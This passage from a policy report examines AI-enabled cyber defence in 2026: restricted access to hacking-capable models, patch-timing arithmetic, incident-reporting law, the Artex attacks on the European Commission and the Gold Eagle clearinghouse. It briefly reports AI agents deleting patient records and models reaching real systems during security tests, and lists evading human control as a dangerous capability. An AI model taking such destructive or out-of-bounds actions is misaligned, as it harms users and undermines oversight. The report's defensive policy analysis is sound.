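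The developers' rules make access harder to steal and limit how long a thief can use it. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and phishing-resistant login. Organisations that use access keys, on any tier, must replace them at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will stop accepting access keys. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

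These controls have gaps. Applicants attest to their own security, which is weaker than an inspection. Some organisations are allowed to use the models internally without Anthropic keeping their data, which makes misuse harder to spot. A week can be long enough for a thief with an AI agent to find several flaws, and an exploit keeps working after the key used to produce it expires. Giving customers only results avoids much of this danger, but a thief with a stolen login could still see the owner's unpatched flaws.

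The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to match each user's access to their work than to deny everyone access. A hospital's security team, for example, can investigate an intrusion without a model that will write exploits for a power grid. Limits of 75 and 25 users also help reduce this risk.

### How long a head start must last

The most serious doubt about differential access is whether it gives defenders enough time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, Chinese equivalents would have appeared between August and November 2026. But GLM-5.2's low score on exploits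 suggests that catching up with Mythos may take longer than usual.

The public already has models of this class, behind safeguards. By September, OpenAI had broadly released GPT-6 Astra. Given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the added isolation and monitoring. Defenders' head start from Glasswing over anyone who can get past those safeguards ended about five months after Glasswing launched.

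A head start protects users from a flaw only if they install the fix before it ends. If it lasts H days, the fix takes F days and installation takes I days, defenders have to find and confirm the flaw by day:

H − F − I

Patch times vary widely. The serious open-source flaws that Mythos found took an average of two weeks. Mosk's figures for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative sent to the Glasswing firms before they had access work out at a typical time of about 110 days. The usual disclosure rules allow 45 days for installation, though a neglected hospital might well take six months. These numbers give the last day on which finding a flaw would still help:

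| Length of head start | Two-week patch, 45 days to install | 110-day patch, 45 days to install | Two-week patch, six months to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Day 61 | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |
| 7 months | Day 151 | Day 55 | Day 16 |
| 12 months | Day 306 | Day 210 | Day 171 |

A four-month lead is enough for well-run organisations to fix urgent flaws, but for little else. Seven months gives most large companies a useful margin. A slow-moving hospital needs close to a year, which is about the longest anyone expects a lead to last.

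The table is also optimistic because it assumes every flaw gets attention as soon as someone confirms it. In the autumn, open-source maintainers were patching about three flaws a day from those Anthropic had reported. At that rate they would fix about 630 in seven months, roughly a tenth of the flaws that outside firms had confirmed by November.

Even a short head start has some value, because defenders only need to find the flaws that attackers will find next, and attackers who later get a similar model will tend to find the same ones. Each serious flaw that a company finds with Mythos and fixes leaves one fewer for attackers to find with later open-weight models.

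The problem returns with each new model, which will find flaws that the last one missed. If attackers stay six months behind and defenders need two months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, defenders can deal with most of each new batch in time. If defenders need eight months, attackers will reach many of the flaws first. Cutting a month from installation helps as much as delaying attackers by another month, and defenders have far more control over installation.

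Defenders outside the programme can't use the model while access is restricted, so longer restrictions aren't always better. How much defenders need the model depends on what they have to fix. Companies that own widely used code should come first, because only they can release patches for it, and everyone downstream has to wait for those patches. Security firms that serve many small customers have a good claim to come next, followed by vetted researchers, who can search the software that the first two groups neglect.

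Giving software companies early access to the most capable models does not fix the familiar weaknesses in an organisation's own systems, such as forgotten keys, that attackers exploited in the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. Organisations can start fixing these without anyone's approval. They can already use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts without joining its verification programme.

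## How should incidents be reported and shared?

An organisation that has just been attacked knows things that could protect the next target, such as how the intruder got in and which tools it used. The autumn's AI-assisted attacks made this knowledge more valuable, because attackers ran the same few frameworks against many organisations. Sharing it with other defenders in time is hard, partly because people use "incident reporting" to mean three different activities.

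### Attacks, misuse and failures

The victim's national response team needs to hear about an attack within hours, so that it can help the victim and look for the same intruder elsewhere. Similar organisations need the technical evidence about as quickly, but they rarely need the victim's name. People whose data the attackers took need to know within days, before fraudsters use it.

An AI developer can report misuse of its model, and may notice an attack before the victim does, because the attacker's requests pass through its computers and sometimes name the target. The target then needs a warning within hours. Other developers need one soon afterwards, since an attacker who loses an account with one company can open another elsewhere. Researchers and legislators can wait weeks because they are interested in trends.

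Anyone can report a dangerous failure of an AI system, such as an office agent deleting patient records or models reaching real systems during security tests, as happened in the summer of 2026. The developer and other users of the same system need the report first, because the failure could also happen to them. Publishing a report of a failure is usually safer than publishing details of an attack, unless someone could trigger the failure on purpose.

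A single event can call for all of these reports. Suppose criminals trick a hospital's scheduling agent into revealing a password, then use a commercial AI model to break into the rest of the network. The hospital would have an attack to report, the model's developer a case of misuse, and the company that sold the scheduling agent a failure, but each would know only part of what happened.

### What the law requires

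European and American laws cover parts of this. In the table, CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

| Law | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and some smaller ones | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National response team or authority |
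| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix exists (flaws) or a month after the 72-hour notice (incidents) | National response team and ENISA, through one platform |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
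| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations that CISA's rule covers | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a payment | CISA |
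| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Any company that chooses to | Technical evidence of a threat, or a defence against one | None | Other companies or the government |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after a model's theft or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger |

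The reporting rules differ in their starting dates as much as in their deadlines. Manufacturers have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the act applies. Flaws that nobody has exploited still go through coordinated disclosure. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which many EU countries passed late. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk AI systems, which EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone until December 2027 for most uses. The general-purpose code is optional, but the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

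American law is less settled. CIRCIA's duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency postponed that rule from October 2025 to 2026. The information-sharing act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then restored it for two short periods, the second ending on 30 September 2026. Legal protection that expires within months gives a company's lawyers little reassurance, and they have to check that it is in force before they approve an exchange.

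The thresholds in the AI laws are too high to cover most AI-enabled attacks. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026 exceeded that sum. But a cyberattack counts only if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, and this theft probably doesn't qualify because people spent months preparing it. If an attacker used a model to steal one hospital's records, the harm would fall far below the threshold.

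Authorities would therefore probably learn of that attack from the hospital, if at all. NIS2 and CIRCIA apply whether or not the attacker used AI. That makes sense for response teams, which have to help either way, but it means the number of reports does not show how many attacks involved AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 1 December, mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but gives no figure.

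### Voluntary channels

The oldest voluntary channels are information sharing and analysis centres, in which organisations from one sector exchange warnings. The US government began encouraging industries to form them in 1998. ENISA's annual survey of threats (2026) acknowledges three centres, for the car industry, aviation and top-level internet domains. Members run similar systems, so a warning from one is likely to matter to the others, and they know each other well enough to be frank. But organisations outside the centre miss the warnings, and other sectors targeted by the same attackers may miss them too. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, lists ten industries in which attackers had used the Artex framework.

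AI developers have a comparable group in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their safeguards. They share this information privately, so a hospital benefits only if a developer acts on what it hears.

A larger problem is that the forum's members are American companies, while the FBI found that the Artex installations that attackers controlled mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were capable and cheap, and did not visibly resist requests presented as authorised security testing. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer sees the requests, so nobody can report the misuse.

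Several developers also publish threat reports. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic had noticed the campaign two months earlier, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its public report explained the method but listed no internet addresses or malicious files, so security teams elsewhere could not use it to search their own records for signs of the same group. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they decide how much to reveal about their own products.

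Most records of AI failures are in public databases. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of news stories. Researchers can use both to find recurring problems. But both depend heavily on the press, so they omit most near misses and anything a company kept quiet, and their entries seldom contain evidence defenders could use. They also cannot establish how common a problem is. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail were well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence were limited.

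### The European Commission attack

The attack on the European Commission in October 2026 tested many of these channels. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it four days later after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission took several applications offline. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days.

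NIS2 does not cover the EU's own institutions, but a 2023 regulation gives them the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. They report incidents to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU bodies. The Commission said it was in contact with CERT-EU and the European Data Protection Supervisor, so the confidential part of the system may have worked as intended.

The public learned of the attack on the European Commission much later. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's top crisis board met urgently in early November and that commissioners were briefed on 18 November. The Commission confirmed the attack the next day, after Politico had reported it.

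| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed | Use to other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | CERT-EU | Artex was "highly likely" to have been used against bodies it protects; no victim named | A tool to look for |
| 13 November | FBI | Artex's methods, targets and preferred models | A detailed list of weaknesses to check |
| 19 November | European Commission | An attack with a publicly available AI tool, which it did not name | Very little |
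| 23 November | European Commission | A leak of names and email addresses from its EU Academy website | A warning for the site's users |
| 5 December | FBI | Internet addresses and signs of Artex activity | Evidence to search for in their own records |

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a good reason not to discuss countermeasures, particularly as he would not say whether the attack was over, but it does little to justify refusing to name the tool. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) notes that CERT-EU had published its warning about Artex more than two weeks earlier, and Politico had by then linked the tool to the Commission.

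An institution can also acknowledge an attack without describing its defences. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had taken some online services down after a cyber incident (quoted in Whitehouse), so people who relied on them at least knew why they had stopped.

Users of EU Academy, which offers courses on EU policy, waited a month after the first detection to be notified. Παναγιωτοπούλου (2026), in *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν*, reported that the Commission posted a notice on the site instead of emailing each user. Anyone with no reason to visit the site that week could easily have missed it.

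Other defenders learned most from the FBI's November alert, which was about Artex in general rather than the Commission. It described attackers finding administrators' passwords in the code of web pages, uploading files without logging in, and entering through suppliers' stolen accounts. In one case the AI agents inventoried security software to find the Windows machines that lacked it. A hospital's IT staff could start looking for each of these weaknesses the same day.

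The FBI's December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws partly on reports people made to the bureau. It includes signs that distinguish Artex from other AI tools, such as a program that identifies itself to websites as "artex-auth-pentest". It also lists 102 internet addresses, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

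This kind of evidence goes stale quickly. The FBI advised organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and a harmless service may now be using it. An attacker can change the program's name in seconds. Martin reported that the NCSC named five frameworks besides Artex and warned that tools come and go. The descriptions of techniques will probably stay useful for longer, because attackers would have to find new ways in and defenders can permanently remove the weaknesses those techniques exploit.

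Even the fastest of these warnings was slow compared with the attacks. The FBI's alert came at least ten weeks after malicious use of Artex began, which the FBI dated to August at the latest. Some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the framework's developer took the original code offline on 8 October and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. Others had already copied the code by then, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex control panels on the open internet.

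The alert also shows how hard it is to report both early and accurately. In the FBI's document, attackers who compromised customers of a ConnectWise backup service gained access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. An organisation that was only targeted needs to check its login records, but one that was breached has to assume its data has been compromised. Agencies that publish early should therefore mark corrections clearly and send them to everyone who received the original.

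### Compulsory or voluntary, confidential or public

The case for compulsory reporting is that reporting burdens the victim but mostly benefits others. A hospital that reports an attack spends staff time, risks embarrassment and may be sued, in order to protect hospitals it has never dealt with. If reporting is optional, many hospitals will stay quiet, which is why a count of attacks on American hospitals had to rely on news stories.

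Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. It often takes time from the people trying to expel the intruder. A vague threshold encourages organisations to report everything, and fear of penalties encourages their lawyers to write as little as possible. CISA estimated that its draft rule under CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations, far more than any agency could follow up individually. Criminals can also exploit disclosure rules. In 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its victim MeridianLink, a software company, had failed to disclose the attack.

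NIS2's reporting rules are a reasonable compromise. The warning due within 24 hours is brief, and mainly has to say whether the victim suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Details come later, and reports of near misses are voluntary. Compulsory misuse reports from AI developers would need a different threshold, because people constantly try to misuse popular models. A sensible threshold would be a credible attempt to attack an identifiable organisation, since somebody can act on that report.

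Public disclosure reaches organisations that belong to no sharing group and lets customers and voters judge how well an institution protects them, but it also informs attackers. Confidential reports can include more detail, but an organisation can use confidentiality to conceal that its own negligence caused the breach. Security teams already manage this trade-off with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. Red restricts it to the people present, amber and green allow progressively wider sharing, and clear, which the FBI used for its November alert, allows sharing with anyone.

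Releasing different facts at different times resolves much of the conflict over disclosure. Other defenders can receive the technical evidence immediately, with the victim's name removed. Affected people need to be told promptly what the attackers took. A full public account, like the one Ireland's health service commissioned after its ransomware attack, can wait until the attackers no longer have access.

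### Liability and the number of portals

Victims often fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA goes further by barring lawsuits over the mere filing of a report and preventing courts from admitting the report as evidence. The information-sharing act protects companies that exchange technical evidence of threats, provided they first remove personal information they know to be irrelevant. The act was designed for material such as malicious addresses, and its coverage of an AI developer's description of a suspicious customer's conversations is less clear.

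Legal protection should cover an incident report but leave the conduct it describes open to challenge. This addresses critics' worry that protection lets careless organisations escape the consequences. For example, a patient whose records leaked should still be able to sue the hospital for ignoring patches, using its maintenance records as evidence. If the protection also covered the failure to patch, the hospital would have less reason to install patches. SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports out of public-records requests and protects certain employees who raise concerns, but it does not excuse developers from liability for harm.

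A victim may also have to report the same attack many times. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. In Europe, a hospital that loses patient data to ransomware may have to file one report under NIS2 and another with the data protection authority. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, that would pass each report to every authority entitled to it.

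A single reporting portal saves work for victims and makes connected attacks easier to notice. It also gathers descriptions of many organisations' weaknesses in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Intruders got into two of CISA's own systems in early 2024. An outage during a large attack would also cut off everyone who relies on the portal. A common form that several agencies accept would remove most of the duplicated work with less risk, although somebody would still have to compare the reports.

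### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their clearance in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

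The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. NASA removes names and other identifying details, analyses the reports and issues alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

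The scheme has lasted because the reporter gains something concrete and the recipient cannot punish anyone. Both features would suit a scheme for reporting dangerous AI failures, especially near misses. An engineer who sees an AI agent almost delete a customer's database is in much the same position as the United crew. A neutral body could collect such accounts from staff at many companies and warn other companies that use the same system.

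Aviation is a much weaker guide to reporting attacks. Attackers can read published reports and adapt, unlike physical hazards such as mountains. A pilot reports something they saw and risks their own licence, but a company's report usually goes through managers and lawyers worried about customers and share prices. Removing an airline's name rarely makes a report less useful, whereas a team responding to an attack may need to know whose network the intruder is in. Careful analysis is also more likely to arrive in time in aviation, because a hazard such as a misleading chart can stay dangerous for months.

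Voluntary aviation reports cannot measure how often a problem occurs, because pilots choose what to report. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that pilots are more willing to report. Voluntary AI incident databases have the same limitation. Aviation partly compensates by requiring a separate agency to investigate accidents, but the AI industry has no equivalent.

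### Does sharing reduce later harm?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on hacked websites. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, sent some site owners and hosting companies a detailed notice that their site was spreading malicious software, sent others a brief notice, and sent a third group nothing. After 16 days, 62% of the sites in the detailed-notice group were clean, compared with 45% in the group that received nothing. Brief notices worked about as well as no notice. An announcement like the Commission's on 19 November, which gave other defenders almost no detail, is therefore unlikely to prevent much.

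*The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) found that companies hired by banks to remove fake banking websites were each unaware of many sites their competitors had already found, and that those sites stayed online longer as a result. The companies had a commercial reason not to share their lists. Notifying customers of breaches also seems to help, though modestly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that American state laws requiring such notice cut the resulting identity theft by about 6%.

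For ransomware the evidence is less direct. CISA uses tips from researchers and companies to warn organisations that an intruder is inside their network but has not yet encrypted anything. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023, though not every warning prevented an attack, and some victims would have noticed the intruder anyway. Still, the attackers who hit Ireland's health service spent eight weeks inside its network, which would have left ample time to act on a warning.

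All of these studies predate attacks by AI agents, which leave less time. A simple calculation helps to show what matters now. If a campaign hits v organisations a day for T days, a warning reaches the remaining targets after L days, and a share q of them act on it successfully, the warning prevents this many attacks:

v × (T − L) × q

Take an invented campaign that hits two organisations a day, with a warning on day 30 that one target in ten acts on:

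| Change | Attacks prevented, 90-day campaign | Attacks prevented, 40-day campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Warning arrives on day 15 | 15 | 5 |
| One in five targets acts on it | 24 | 4 |

Faster warnings matter most in short campaigns. In a long one, like the abuse of Artex that began by August and was still going on in December, it can help more to increase the number of organisations able to act on a warning. Legal deadlines affect only part of the delay L, because they cover only the time from when the victim becomes aware of the attack to when the authority receives the report. They don't cover the time needed to detect the attack beforehand, or to check the evidence, publish it and get someone at the next hospital to read it afterwards.

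A warning cannot help an organisation whose attacker is already inside and needs only three hours to finish. In such cases, the FBI's December notice recommends automatic containment, in which software cancels stolen credentials and isolates affected machines before a person reviews the decision. This also preserves more evidence for the organisation's report, because the intruder has less time to destroy it.

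## What would a national clearinghouse do?

A national clearinghouse would collect flaws that defenders have found and get them fixed before attackers use them, whereas incident reports help other organisations only after someone has been attacked. It would keep many parties from scanning the same code, confirm that reported flaws are real, rank them, and get patches to users in a sensible order. Any single company would struggle to do this because it sees only its own findings and whatever others choose to share.

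### One flaw, five finders

Suppose a bank, a cloud provider, an AI developer, a government department and a one-person research firm run similar AI models on the same free library for opening compressed files, and all five find the same flaw in one week. One volunteer maintains the library, and 300 commercial products contain it.

Without a coordinator, each finder pays separately to scan the code and confirm that the flaw is real. The maintainer gets five reports that describe the flaw differently, rate it anywhere from minor to critical and set different publication dates. She has to work out that all five concern the same flaw, and the earliest date effectively becomes everyone's deadline. Meanwhile, the cloud provider fixes its own public copy of the code, which lets attackers study the repair before she has released one. Most of the 300 product makers learn about the flaw on publication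 day, at the same time as attackers.

With a coordinator, the bank could have registered its plan to scan the library, and the others could have searched something else. If all five had already found the flaw, the coordinator would match their reports, have one team confirm the flaw, and send the maintainer a single report with the researcher's exploit and the cloud provider's draft patch. Everyone would agree on one disclosure date, and the makers of the most exposed products would get time to prepare updates.

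The duplicates also indicate how easily attackers could find the flaw. If 20 participants searched the library that week and five found the flaw, an attacker with similar tools has roughly a one in four chance of finding it each week, or 68% over four weeks. A coordinator who knows how many participants searched can make this estimate and move the flaw up the queue. A clearinghouse that eliminated all duplicate scanning would lose one of its best signs of how easy a flaw is to find.

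### The 2024 proposal for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI capabilities rather than software flaws. It defines a dual-use capability as one that could seriously threaten public safety or security but might also help defenders. Its examples include finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, helping non-experts make biological weapons, and evading human control.

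Three groups would take part. "Finders", such as AI developers and independent researchers, would report evidence of a dangerous capability, some because the law required it and others by choice. A "coordinator" inside the US government would receive the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", who would act on them. Defenders would mainly be government agencies, in working groups with a designated lead, but would also include AI companies and firms that rent out computing power. The aim would be to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability became public knowledge.

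The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use that skill to secure critical infrastructure first. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, but chose the defenders itself. In the other case, an open-source biology tool makes pathogens easier to design, and reports would let governments follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

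A capability is harder to report than a flaw because it has no obvious boundary and no patch. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. With vague definitions, some companies would report everything to avoid liability, and others would hold back for fear that legal protections didn't cover them. The proposal therefore called for a common vocabulary for reports and triage, but left open how to test models for these capabilities.

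O'Brien and colleagues built on reporting duties that President Biden imposed on developers in a 2023 executive order. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, so any successor needed a new legal basis.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers software flaws and model capabilities in separate sections.

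Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for flaws. The Treasury leads it and must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse's duties include all four jobs described above, as well as searching for flaws itself. Trump provided no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 financial year funds for it.

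The agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". If this rule had existed when Anthropic launched Glasswing, the government's 30 days would have ended when the launch partners got Mythos Preview, not when the public got a similar model. Officials would also help the developer choose those partners, which would give a public body some say in a decision Anthropic made alone in April.

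The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing of models, but developers may still wonder how voluntary the arrangement is. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relented weeks later. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such episodes affect companies' willingness to comply.

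The order's largest omission is that it does not connect its two halves. Suppose the NSA uses its 30 days with a new model to search a popular operating system and finds 200 flaws. The order does not require the NSA to send them to the clearinghouse, or to tell the system's developer by any particular date. It also provides no channel for independent researchers to report that a released model has a dangerous ability, although O'Brien and colleagues had asked developers to create one.

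### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no count and named no companies. Officials told reporters that engineers from government and industry would triage and fix flaws together, and that Mythos would be among the models used to search for them. They were still building a system to share details of flaws with the people who needed them without leaks.

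SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. One publicly known participant is WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for water utilities, which confirms its participation and invites its members to apply in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

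The clearinghouse would receive vulnerability reports through VINCE, an existing online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software, including AI, would analyse and rank the reports. The most important would go to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled coordinated disclosure for decades and can contact the affected developers.

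By August, officials described a more modest project than the order had. In a fact sheet quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), CISA called Gold Eagle "a software capability" for receiving, validating and deduplicating AI-enabled reports. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, CISA intended it to supplement private efforts, not replace them.

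Several organisations outside government already do parts of this work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, saw no need for the government to join them. He would rather rebuild CISA. Congress had already given it the job of warning people about flaws, but it has since lost many of its staff and partnerships. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thought the Treasury lacked both the mission and the relationships for the work. The Treasury's best claim to the role is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

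The number of analysts may matter more than who leads the clearinghouse. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC did not have the money for a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months for review. A slow clearinghouse can be worse than none, because if a finder sends a report only to Gold Eagle and it waits there for six weeks, the maintainer learns of the flaw six weeks later than if the finder had emailed her directly.

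### Confirming flaws or ranking them

Experts disagree about how much help people need in telling real flaws from false ones. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about this was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had learned to use the new models well. Moussouris countered in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that people still did most of the validation. The Glasswing figures partly support both views. Outside firms confirm most of Claude's candidate flaws, but people still do the confirming, and Claude often overrates severity. A coordinator could therefore help most by ranking flaws by severity.

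A government can help rank vulnerabilities in a way no software company can, because it knows which industries foreign spies and criminal groups are targeting. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, calling for "ruthless prioritization".

No central list of the most urgent updates can be right for every organisation. CISA uses four criteria to decide which updates federal agencies should install first, and according to Moussouris, at least two of them depend on the organisation. A flaw in software for viewing X-rays may be urgent for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. A clearinghouse can establish facts that are the same everywhere, such as whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the patch works, but each organisation has to combine these with what it knows about its own systems.

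The commentary *Found fast, fixed slow*, published by CyberScoop, draws on the experience of HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for others. It recommends judging the clearinghouse by what gets fixed, and publishing how long patches take and how many users install them. It warns that the new body could otherwise become "a backlog generator". It also recommends software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. In the compression library example, the coordinator could use them to identify the 300 products that contain the library. Moussouris wants the government to measure repair times before the programme grows, because without a baseline nobody will know whether the programme helped.

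### How many finders have to join

Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, as Moussouris points out. Everyone else will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly. Lorenc likewise doubts that most finders will think of it first. How much this matters depends on the job. If *n* organisations find the same flaw and each takes part with probability *p*, the chance that the clearinghouse hears of it is:

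1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The maintainer gets a separate report from each organisation that stays outside, plus one merged report if the clearinghouse has heard of the flaw. For the five finders of the compression flaw, that gives:

| Share of finders who take part | Chance that the clearinghouse hears of the flaw | Average reports to the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 97% | 3.5 |
| 80% | Over 99% | 2.0 |
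| 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Even if only half the finders took part, the clearinghouse would almost certainly know about this flaw and could warn product makers. But the maintainer would still get most of the duplicate reports. A voluntary body is therefore much better placed to spread warnings than to reduce maintainers' workload. The table also makes it look more effective than it would be, because many flaws have only one finder, and the clearinghouse hears of those only if that finder takes part.

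Companies have legal reasons not to take part. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Officials rely on the 2015 information-sharing law to reassure such companies, and one told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Congress has since extended the law again, but only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

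### A store of unpatched flaws

Anyone who stole a clearinghouse's database could use it against thousands of organisations at once. Moussouris called such a database a "bug jackpot", and the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern. The government's security record adds to the concern. Besides the intrusions into two of CISA's systems in 2024, the agency left access keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

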